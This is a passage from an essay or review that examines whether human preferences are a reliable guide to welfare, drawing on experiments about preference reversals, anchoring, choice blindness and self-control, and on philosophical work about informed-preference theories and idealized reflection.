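This explains why some preferences in this debate are poor guides to welfare. The father isn't trying to benefit himself, and the Jayamma who turns down the promotion may be a poor judge of what would benefit her. But when Ruth chooses the cheaper of two identical phone contracts, she is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of how to do it, so her choice is good evidence of what is better for her.

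Fumagalli objects that people often fail to meet these conditions, as Hausman acknowledges, and that it can be hard to tell whether they do. That limits how useful the view is, but it doesn't show that the view is false. If someone's preferences are unreliable, an economist ought to stop relying on them. A more serious problem is that Hausman's platitudes about health and enjoyment don't help when theories of welfare disagree, as they do about the mathematician.

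### Fumagalli's defense of informed preferences

Fumagalli holds that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, and he defends this view against five objections. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person. He replies that economists can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without claiming anything about how the mind produces them. This seems right, and it makes his view more modest than the one Infante and colleagues attacked. He also argues that satisfying such preferences tends to increase the payoffs that matter to people's welfare. But Hausman and McPherson could accept that as a reason to use informed preferences as evidence of welfare.

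Critics also doubt that anyone can work out what a person's informed preferences are. Fumagalli answers that people are rarely inconsistent enough to make this impossible, and that they often revise cyclical choices once they notice the cycle. Even when choices vary with how a seller presents something, economists can set limits on how much it is worth to the buyer. If a woman would pay up to $8 for a lamp in one display and up to $12 in another, buying it for $5 is good for her and buying it for $15 is bad. At $10, economists can't tell from her choices whether buying it is good for her. This is a good reply for lamps, but it doesn't help with Helen's choice of city.

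One objection is that a thing isn't good for someone just because she prefers it, however informed she is. Fumagalli replies that a defender of informed preferences doesn't need a complete list of what makes lives go well, and can accept that satisfying a preference sometimes benefits a person through the satisfaction she feels. He adds that people agree about most cases, and that other theories of welfare have disputed cases too.

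That doesn't show that informed preferences determine welfare, because in the cases people agree about, preferences could just as well be evidence of something else. Only the disputed cases, such as worthless aims and self-sacrifice, could decide between these views. Fumagalli mentions these two only in a footnote, and says defenders of informed preferences can take different positions on them.

Others complain that economists use the word "preference" for different things, including choices, feelings and judgments. Fumagalli thinks they can use different conceptions for different purposes. That is reasonable for building models, but a theory of what welfare consists in has to be more definite. If you gave away the last slice of pizza, for example, that was best for you if preferring something means choosing it, but probably not if it means finding it appealing.

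Finally, some critics would replace preferences with the more basic desires behind them. Fumagalli answers that economists can separate basic preferences from those that depend on beliefs. He adds that people's basic desires can be vague, and that theorists who rely on desires disagree about which ones should count. He is right that switching to desires wouldn't solve the problem by itself. His defense as a whole gives economists good reasons to keep using informed preferences, but it doesn't show that satisfying them is what makes a life go well.

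### Why this does not license paternalism

Even if people can be wrong about their own good, it doesn't follow that others may overrule them. A theory of welfare doesn't settle who may interfere, just as it didn't settle what the maker of Ruth's phone lock should do. To justify forcing the mathematician off the lawn, a dean would have to know that her life was going badly and that forcing her to stop would improve it. He would also have to show that he had the right to force her, which no fact about her welfare could establish.

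Some of these theories even give reasons against interfering. An objective-list theorist can put autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is good for a person in itself. On a hybrid theory, forcing the mathematician back to theorems that bore her would do her no good.

Nussbaum avoids paternalism by making capabilities the political goal and leaving people to decide whether to use them. A government following her approach would make sure Jayamma could get a fairly paid job, but wouldn't make her take it. Baber also wants women like Jayamma to have more options, although she rejects Nussbaum's explanation of why they are badly off.

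Measuring welfare by endorsement also doesn't rule out paternalism. Fumagalli notes that some critics think informed-preference theories lead economists to support unjustified interference. An official who believes he knows what Ruth would want on reflection could lock her phone every night and say he was only giving her what she really preferred.

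## How consistent people's preferences are in experiments

An official who locks Ruth's phone to give her what she "really" prefers assumes that she has a settled preference. But she gives one answer at noon and another at midnight. Whether that counts against his assumption depends on why her answers differ. Psychologists and economists have studied cases like hers for more than fifty years.

Some inconsistency is *noise*. A person has a steady preference but sometimes misreports it, because she isn't paying attention or the options are nearly equal. Asking her several times and taking her most common answer should then reveal the preference. In cases of *construction*, she has no preference until someone asks, and she forms one from whatever the question brings to mind. Her answers may be quite regular, but they shift in a predictable direction when the question changes. In cases of *conflict*,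 she has two lasting preferences that favor different options, and which one prevails depends on the circumstances.

If Ruth's answers vary only because of random noise, a friend can still work out what she prefers. But if she constructs her preference when the friend asks, there was no preference to discover beforehand, and if her preferences conflict, the friend will discover two. Inconsistent answers therefore support skeptics about a unified self only if much of the inconsistency isn't noise.

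### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The clearest evidence that people construct their preferences comes from gambling experiments, because an experimenter can ask for the same preference in two ways. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

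The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Careless answers would not be so lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, and no combination of error rates fitted the results. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

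Lichtenstein and Slovic think someone who names a price starts from the amount she could win and then lowers it, but not by enough. The long shot has the bigger prize, so she overprices it. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point, and the odds matter more. Reversals were less common when 66 other students named the most they would pay for a bet, because buying prices were lower than selling prices.

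People still reversed their preferences when they played for real money. In one experiment, fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. Six students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

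Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student shows both noise and construction. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times he was offered the pair. He priced the long shot at 500 points, then 650, then 550, and the safe bet at 400 every time. The variation in his long-shot prices looks like noise, which averaging would remove, but the average would still be well above 400 and contradict his choices. At his final prices, he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 400. He would end up where he started but 150 points poorer, like Helen, who paid to stay in Los Angeles.

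The experimenter explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to resolve it. Six readily changed an answer, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their points, and two refused. One student said he was using two different models, each good enough for betting, and wouldn't change them.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, separated random variation in people's choices from other inconsistency. They asked 184 people to choose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, and to choose repeatedly between each bet and various certain sums. If someone took a bet about as often as she took £7, Loomes and Pogrebna inferred that it was worth about £7 to her. Only 13 people ranked the bets differently by these inferred values than by direct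 choice.

The participants also stated the value of each bet directly, by moving a slider that always started at zero. This time 117 people chose the safe bet but put a higher value on the long shot, and one person did the opposite. Eighty-five of the 117 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

So people ranked these bets fairly consistently when choosing between them, and naming a value seems to be a different mental process with its own regularities. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which process reveals the true preference. The mismatch between the two is a problem for a government that surveys people on what a wetland is worth to them, since it might fund a project that the same people would vote against. We can infer less from this mismatch about what people value. Hardly anyone has needed to put a value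 on a one-in-four chance of £50, so it isn't surprising that people make up an answer on the spot.

### Choices that vary without going in circles

Helen's cycle would matter more if experiments showed that many people have cyclic preferences like hers. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles between gambles whose odds get slightly worse as the prizes get bigger. But people often choose differently when they see the same pair twice, and these changes can look like cyclic preferences.

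Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used a test that can distinguish the two. Suppose Helen switches among the three rankings that would repair her cycle, holding each on a third of days. Her preferences are transitive every day. But two of the rankings put New York above San Francisco, two put San Francisco above Los Angeles, and two put Los Angeles above New York. A year's record of her choices would therefore show that she made each of the three choices in her cycle about two-thirds of the time.

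If her ranking is transitive every day, she can hold at most two of those three preferences on any given day, so their frequencies can add up to at most 200%. Making each choice two-thirds of the time reaches exactly that limit. If she made each choice 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, so her preferences would have to form a cycle on some days.

Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 people choose between pairs of gambles, 20 times for each pair, and tested each person's choices against conditions of this kind. Nearly everyone's choices were compatible with transitive rankings that varied. Chance can also make a group look as if its members share a cycle. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a case where 100 people all have variable but transitive preferences about two bets and a sum of money. On average, about 12 would choose in one cycle and only two or three in the opposite one. Under an ordinary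 statistical test, that imbalance would be evidence of intransitivity.

Michael Birnbaum objected that Regenwetter's method could miss people with cyclic preferences, because it uses only how often a person makes each choice and assumes that her choices are independent of one another. Even if it does miss some, the evidence that cyclic preferences are common is weaker than it once seemed.

This supports thin coherence, but Helen needs more than that. If her ranking changes from day to day, there is still no city that she simply prefers, even though her preferences are coherent every morning. A defender of coherence could treat her most frequent ranking as her real one, but in this example all three rankings are equally frequent.

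### Prices that begin from an arbitrary number

Consistent choices may also come from memory. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy something. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered an average of $16.

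These students may not have known much about keyboards. To rule out that explanation, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people, mostly MIT students, listen to a 30-second scream through headphones and then say how much money they would need to hear it again. Before naming a price, some considered whether they would do it for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60, although both had just heard what they were pricing.

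The students were much more consistent about which things they preferred. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person begins with only a rough range of acceptable prices. Something arbitrary may determine her first answer, and she then keeps later answers consistent with it. If she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she must be willing to pay more for the better one. Someone who remembered all her choices could therefore be perfectly transitive without having had any preference before the first of them. Transitive choices like those that Regenwetter and colleagues found thus don't prove that people had preferences before they started choosing.

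Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the size of the effect. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) collect 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and describe the later results as weaker and less consistent than the early ones.

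*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* analyzes 2,601 results on numerical anchors of all kinds. On average, high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, an effect that remained large after corrections for unpublished studies. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number. Incentives also seemed to weaken it, but they made no difference in a 1,968-person experiment described in the preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*.

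A social security number is a random anchor, so the keyboard result is probably a poor guide to how arbitrary ordinary prices are. People do seem to take a number as a hint when it could plausibly be one. Arbitrary prices are a bigger problem for some theories of welfare than for others. They matter less if a theory only ranks a person's options, since the students knew which wine they preferred. But a summative theory requires a measure of how *much* a person wants each thing, and one of the few ways to measure that is by what she would give up to get it.

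### Defending answers they never gave

A person who constructs a preference may still give reasons for it afterwards. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand them the other one. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, or about a quarter if we include those who said later that they had suspected something. Many of the rest explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness.

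A preference between two strangers' faces has little to do with anyone's welfare, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people to rate statements in a survey, for example that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% clearly argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

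In the last week of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, the same group altered 162 voters' answers to a survey so that the totals favored the opposing coalition. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes. By the end, the researchers counted 48% of the voters as open to voting for the other side, whereas ordinary polls put the figure at 10% at most.

Some of these people may have been too polite to contradict the form. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) provides evidence that politeness isn't the whole explanation. It reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. Participants in the first experiment corrected about half of the altered answers. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved toward the false answers, and had moved much further if they had been asked to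 argue for them.

This counts against one of Ekstrom's tests for a person's real values, which is how willing the person is to defend them. These people were willing to defend opinions that a researcher had given them a minute earlier, so fluent reasons are weak evidence that someone has endorsed an opinion for long, or at all.

The participants may still have had values. A woman who cares about both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for or against reading other people's e-mail, and the trick may only have changed which of the two she had in mind. She lacked a settled view about how much of one to give up for the other.

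### Wanting one thing and aiming at another

Ruth's trouble looks different from these cases, because she doesn't make up her wish to sleep when someone asks about it, and the craving returns every night. Wilhelm Hofmann, Roy Baumeister and colleagues measured how common such conflict is in *Everyday Temptations* (2012). For a week, 205 adults in Germany carried devices that signaled them several times a day to report any desire they were having or had just had. They reported 7,827 desires and said nearly half conflicted at least a little with another goal. They acted on about 17% of the desires they tried to resist and about 70% of the rest. They were relatively bad at resisting television and the internet.

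People may overstate their self-control, and the study doesn't show which side of a conflict was better for anyone. But participants could usually name both the desire and the goal it threatened, which we would expect if their preferences conflicted but not if they varied at random. More than half of the desires conflicted with nothing, so for most of an ordinary day a person can do what she wants without deciding which of her preferences counts.

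In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people would act on the goal of using their phones less if they had the means. They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a random group of them an app for setting daily limits on their own use, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody paid this group to use their phones less, and those who liked their habits didn't have to use the app. Over 12 weeks, the group with the app spent about 22 minutes a day less than the others on social media, web browsers and video, a reduction of 16%.

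People set limits on their late-night scrolling in advance, and kept doing so for weeks. This is better evidence of a lasting wish to scroll less than a survey answer would be. If the scrolling were only noise around a steady preference, they would have had no reason to set limits in advance.

Another group received money to cut back on phone use for three weeks. They used their phones about 56 minutes less a day during that time and about 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended. So the craving comes partly from past use, and it weakens when people use their phones less.

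Allcott and colleagues estimate that lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model, which treats a person's plans for the future as what she really wants and her use in the moment as a departure from it. The experiment shows that both preferences are real and that they conflict. The model gives plans the same authority over choices in the moment that Watson gave to calm judgment, but the experiment doesn't test that assumption.

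### Moral judgments repeated over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied a choice closer to what people would call their values than bets and keyboards are. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including the years of life each would gain, the time each had waited, their dependents and any violent crimes. The researchers analyzed answers from 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

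When shown the same pair repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. For comparison, in ten coin tosses the less common result comes up about 38% of the time on average. Answers were most consistent when nearly every consideration favored one patient, and much less consistent when several favored each. People who weighed more considerations were also less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent.

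Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's preferences had changed or only their answers. For each session, they fitted a simple model to all 60 of a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each of the eight considerations that day. They then used the models from two different days to predict her choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how far beyond chance the predictions agreed. If the predictions agreed even though her answers to the repeated pairs had changed, she was probably wavering over close cases. If the predictions disagreed, her weights might have changed.

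A split at the midpoint of each measure classed 147 participants as relatively steady on both and 153 as relatively unsteady on both. Another 55 had unsteady answers but steady models, and 49 had steady answers but unsteady models. Agreement between models also declined slightly as the days between sessions increased, which is consistent with some real change in preferences.

This separates the possibilities only roughly. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so a careless participant would seem to change her principles as well as her answers. The two measures did tend to be correlated. Even a clear change in the weights is hard to interpret. Many of the steadier people came to rely more on whichever consideration mattered most to them, perhaps because they were working out what they thought, or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices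 alone can't show why someone changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The work on choice blindness suggests that those reasons will need some checking too.

The difference matters for any system that learns what people value from their choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's own answers, it mispredicted the doubly unsteady group's other answers 16 percentage points more often than the doubly steady group's. The study can't show what the model should have predicted. If someone's answers changed because they came to care more about waiting time, a model should follow the change, but it should ignore a change that happened because they were answering on a crowded bus.

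### The stability of broad values

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that sorts preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to broad values such as security, achievement and benevolence. It describes these values as relatively persistent, although they too shift between generations and over a lifetime. Older people, for instance, tend to care more about close relationships and less about novelty.

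Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016). People largely kept their positions relative to one another, so those who cared more than others about tradition at the start still did at the end. In *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009), Anat Bardi and colleagues found that when a person's values change, the changes tend to be related. Someone who comes to care more about achievement usually also comes to care more about power, which is compatible with it, and less about the welfare of others, which often competes with it. This is some evidence for thick coherence, because separate attitudes drifting at random wouldn't follow this pattern.

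But these studies make values look steady because they don't require people to trade one value against another. A woman can rate loyalty and success as very important every three years without having to give up either. The kidney study did require trade-offs, and people's answers were least steady when the most considerations conflicted. Kanwal and Tran likewise say that values shape broad patterns of choice without determining particular choices.

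How consistent people's preferences are therefore depends on the kind of preference. The prices people put on things depend heavily on how they are asked. Their choices between small, similar options vary, but mostly around an underlying ranking. Cravings and long-term goals can conflict with each other and still both last for years. Broad values are the most stable, but people don't reliably weigh them against each other in the same way. Helen may care about theater, living without a car and cheerful winters for the rest of her life but weigh them differently in January and in June, and in her table those weights determined where she should live.

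## Whether reflection leads to one answer

Helen might settle how much theater and winter should count by thinking about them for longer. People do change their minds this way, and with enough time and all the facts, her answer might stop changing between January and June. Informed-preference accounts of welfare assume that it would, although they don't require her to ever reach that point. If her reflection could lead to two different conclusions depending on how she went about it, these accounts give her two answers or none.

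### Living every life

The informed Helen can compare her possible lives fairly only if she knows what each would be like from the inside. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives. Someone choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, imagines that she could choose well if she could see both lives fully at once.

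Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the idea is unworkable. Suppose the informed person lives her possible lives one after another and remembers them all. What an experience is like often depends on what she hasn't done before. Someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what it would have been like to have her first kiss with somebody else. Likewise, if Helen lived in New York for twenty years and then in San Francisco for twenty, she would arrive in Los Angeles missing both. She would learn what Los Angeles is like for a person with that history, which isn't what she wanted to know.

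Helen could instead lose her memory between lives. Each Helen would then know her own city properly but couldn't compare it with the others. If the New York Helen favors New York and the Los Angeles Helen favors Los Angeles, nobody can judge between them. If she got all her memories back at the end, she could compare the cities, but she would remember sixty years in three cities and might not feel about any of them as the Helen who lived there did.

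Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), adds that full information would remove limits that help shape how people value anything. A woman who remembered four hundred marriages might see little special in any one of them, but that gives a woman with one marriage no reason to care less about hers.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that the argument works only if the informed person must never make a mistake. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time. One reader imagines two people who live for a single day, one reading a good book and the other being attacked by angry baboons, and argues that nobody needs a bird's-eye view to say which life is better. Gwern answers with an analogy from computing. Anyone can see that a program whose only command is "halt" will stop, but this doesn't refute Alan Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program,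 whether it will stop.

Both points seem right. A person can compare many lives well enough without having lived them, so Sobel's argument doesn't make information useless. The argument is strongest in cases like Helen's, where the options are close and each would change the person judging them.

### Whether the informed person's verdict binds the actual one

Even if a fully informed Helen were possible, the actual Helen could ask why she should listen to that version of herself. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Information can weaken this connection.

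Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, examines one version of her objection, which is that the full-information account identifies a person with her present motives and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. For example, a timid man might admire courage. An informed but equally timid version of him might recommend a quiet life, and he could reasonably answer that he had hoped to become a different kind of person. Beaulieu replies that the man's admiration for courage is also one of his present motives, so the informed version would take it into account. This reply helps as long as the man would still admire courage once he was informed.

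The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks a fully informed person would be stranger than most philosophers admit, because holding every relevant fact in mind would take something more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain as big as a galaxy, which shows him its favorite world. In that world, tiny mirrored machines bounce light around in intricate patterns, computing something for which Carlsmith has no concept. The giant version of him can explain only that it is a little like happiness and probably isn't conscious.

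Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the giant warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process as the giant, but he still can't tell whether the giant has noticed something precious or has just become alien.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that what is good for a person should be able to motivate her and that her view of it should be well informed. He argues that no theory can satisfy both. That seems true of theories that appeal to the galaxy-sized mind, but the conflict is milder if we require only information that a real person could take in, as Fumagalli does. Helen would then still be recognizably herself once informed, and for that reason might still be unable to choose a city.

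### Why idealize at all

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People change a watch's battery because the watch is then more likely to show the right time. If the watch *determined* the time, there would be no point in changing the battery, because whatever it showed would be correct. In the same way, if Helen's preferences make things good for her, it isn't clear why anyone should want to improve them first. Improving them makes obvious sense only if they are supposed to track something independent of them.

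Defenders could say that informed preferences give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch thinks this amounts to patching the theory to fit answers they already believed. He grants that their position is stronger if they admit to revising the ordinary idea of value instead of explaining it.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers Enoch with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has her rinse her mouth between flavors, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order in case toothpaste has spoiled the first spoonful. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream itself. They don't assume that there is a flavor she *ought* to like best, or that the test will have any particular result. Sobel thinks information likewise ensures that people's preferences respond to the options themselves. If a woman wants to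 marry her high-school sweetheart only because she is wrong about what the marriage would be like, then in one sense she wants the marriage she has imagined rather than the one she would have.

This is a good reason to inform people's preferences, and it doesn't depend on a separate truth about what is good for them. But Sobel accepts that the reason weakens if nobody can accurately forecast the options, and he argued in an earlier paper that nobody can do this for whole lives.

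His reply also doesn't justify the other improvements that defenders of idealization tend to include, such as calmness, willpower and consistency. Careful tasting tells a woman what lemon and chocolate are like, but it won't give her a favorite if she prefers lemon in hot weather and chocolate in cold. Carlsmith makes the same distinction with the example of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot. The facts correct his mistake because he already knew what he wanted. It is harder for reflection to resolve a conflict between a person's values, as some people hope it will.

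### Choosing a way to reflect

Someone has to specify what counts as reflecting well, since a blow to the head can also change what a person values. Carlsmith considers three grounds for choosing a reflection procedure and finds problems with all of them.

One way of reflecting might have special authority whether or not the person endorses it. The best candidate is reflection with full information, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But the starting point has to matter too. If we enlarged an ant's mind until it knew everything and then asked what it wanted, few people would think the answer showed what ants truly value.

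Facts also don't tell a person how to weigh her values. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit. This leaves open how much a simple principle should count against a strong judgment about a case. In science, simple theories often turn out to be true, which gives scientists a reason to favor them. That reason doesn't apply to a person's values on the view Carlsmith is examining, because it holds that there is no independent truth about them.

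A second possibility is to choose the procedure according to the person's actual attitudes. If Ruth trusts calm reflection, we ask what she would conclude when calm. But she may be as divided about this as she is about the videos, trusting her calm judgment at noon and her feelings at midnight. In that case she can't settle the matter by her preferred method, because she would first need a way to decide which method she prefers.

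This approach also makes her opinion about how to reflect immune to criticism, although it is only one of her attitudes. If her favorite method would lead her to drop her closest friend, she could reasonably decide that the method was flawed. Some people also favor methods that end inquiry early, such as believing whatever a particular preacher tells them. One might say that they wouldn't choose such a method if they knew better.

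The third possibility is that the right procedure is the one the person would choose if she were idealized. This is circular, because we would already need a procedure to idealize her before she chooses. We could avoid the circle by accepting any self-ratifying procedure, meaning one that the person endorses after going through it.

Unfortunately, a procedure for forming values can easily pass the test of being endorsed by the person who went through it, because people who acquire a value usually approve of whatever gave it to them. Consider a man who joins a cult and, after weeks of chanting and very little sleep, comes to value obedience above all. He will probably be grateful for those weeks, because he thinks they taught him what matters. His sister spends the same weeks reading accounts by former members and comes to value her independence more than ever. She is also glad she did, so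 both procedures pass.

Distrusting any influence that could have instilled the opposite values just as easily would exclude the cult, since exhaustion and chanting might have made the man devoted to almost anything. But it would also cast doubt on a child's love of her home town, because she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there. Hardly anyone thinks this discredits her love. The test would also miss troubling influences that depend heavily on their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns generous readers into egoists. A generous man who knows about the novel can predict that he would be glad he had read it, but he still has to decide whether to read it.

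Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten who must approve each step. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed, and a further panel might catch one that the hundred had missed. Real people have to stop somewhere for practical reasons, but if the result *constitutes* a person's good, the stopping point needs a better justification.

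### The order of the arguments

Even a single agreed procedure could produce several answers if the order of its steps matters. Suppose Helen reads two memoirs, one by an actor and one by someone who escaped the northern winter. Whichever she reads first doubles the weight she gives to its subject and leaves her unconvinced by the other author's complaints. By the totals in her table, New York comes first if she starts with the actor's memoir, and Los Angeles if she starts with the other. She reads the same two books either way, so requiring her to know everything in them can't decide between the results.

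This is path dependence, and it seems common in ordinary life. People come to love the subjects their best teachers taught, and take up the causes of the people they marry. The choice blindness experiments on political opinions provide some direct evidence, because thinking up reasons made an accidental starting point more influential a week later. But a week is short, and the participants didn't have all the information they might have wanted, so the effect might fade with longer, better-informed reflection.

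### Too many ideal selves

The philosopher Horne argues that idealization tends to give a person more options. It removes some, such as drinking a glass of petrol that she mistook for gin, but it adds everything she would want if she knew about it. She may never have heard of kiwi fruit but would love it if she tried it, and the same may be true of many careers.

Horne imagines a woman, Greenie, who wants health, friendship, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. Her ideal self might be a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. It might also be an eco-terrorist who blows up power stations and finds great companionship in doing so. Each version could be informed and consistent. If a single ideal self can appreciate all these lives, she may find several equally attractive. If no single self can appreciate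 them all, Greenie has several ideal selves, and some of them will be appalled by the others.

Horne objects to solving this by choosing the ideal self most like the actual Greenie, because likeness can be measured in several ways, for instance by how many of her present values survive or by how strong those values are. Also, Greenie was idealized because her present values might be mistaken, so similarity to them is a doubtful reason for choosing an ideal self.

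If a person's ideal selves disagree, they could vote. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, addresses the same problem in ethics, where idealized advisers might still rank the options differently. Horne considers the Borda count, in which each voter gives her last choice no points, the next one up a point, and so on. He expects voting to favor moderate options, so Greenie would probably not become a terrorist. But voting can fail for someone like Helen, whose preferences among three cities form a cycle. Suppose she has three ideal selves, one for each ranking that would repair the cycle. Every city gets one first place, one second and one third, so the Borda count gives each city three points. If the selves vote on two cities at a time, New York beats San Francisco, San Francisco beats Los Angeles, and Los Angeles beats New York, each by two votes to one, which is the same cycle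 she started with.

Horne is fairly confident that a cleverer voting rule would break such ties, but he rejects the vote anyway because Greenie would have no idea how to work out the result and little reason to care about it if she did. Her ideal selves might all have supported the winner for incompatible reasons.

Horne's own solution lets the actual person choose among her possible ideal selves. Greenie would pick one of them if she were aware of them all, and she should do whatever that self would want her to do. Horne compares this self to a trustee, since its authority comes from her even though it doesn't follow her present wishes. He points out that people already do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

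This solution respects Greenie's own judgment, and it limits that judgment to selves who have made no mistakes. But as Horne says, it works only if the actual person would make a definite choice. Ruth might choose a disciplined self at noon and an easygoing one at midnight. Fixing the time of the choice would require a reason to prefer that time. Ruth would also have to appreciate all her ideal selves to choose between them, and if Sobel is right, even a much better informed person couldn't do that.

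### What people do when they reconsider

Experiments can show whether people make their choices consistent when they notice a conflict, though they can't produce ideal selves. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which principles they wanted their choices to follow, tempted them to break those principles, and then let them reconsider.

In the first stage, participants saw a series of rules, explained with colored circles. Six were standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who would choose A from A, B and C to choose it from A and B alone. Participants could adopt a rule or go on choosing for themselves. If they adopted it, the rule might be used to make a choice that determined their pay.

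People may adopt rules just to please an experimenter or save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore included six opposite rules, such as one under which someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. Participants adopted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their conflicting answers and let them change the lottery choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave everything alone. In 47% of conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave up the axiom. In just over a third, they left the conflict as it was, still saying that they wanted to follow the axiom.

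These results support the idea that many people want to be coherent and regard some of their inconsistent choices as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not conclude that violations are mistakes in general. In a shorter online experiment on one axiom, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom, and those who did so were quick. That could mean they had a strong preference for the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or that they didn't think very hard about it.

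Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data for each axiom separately. Some people will revise their choices whenever someone points out a conflict, so the paper compares people who broke an axiom they had adopted with people who broke an opposite rule they had adopted. For transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, people were more willing to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. There was no reliable difference for the other four axioms. A new online experiment with 451 people on independence of irrelevant alternatives confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects.

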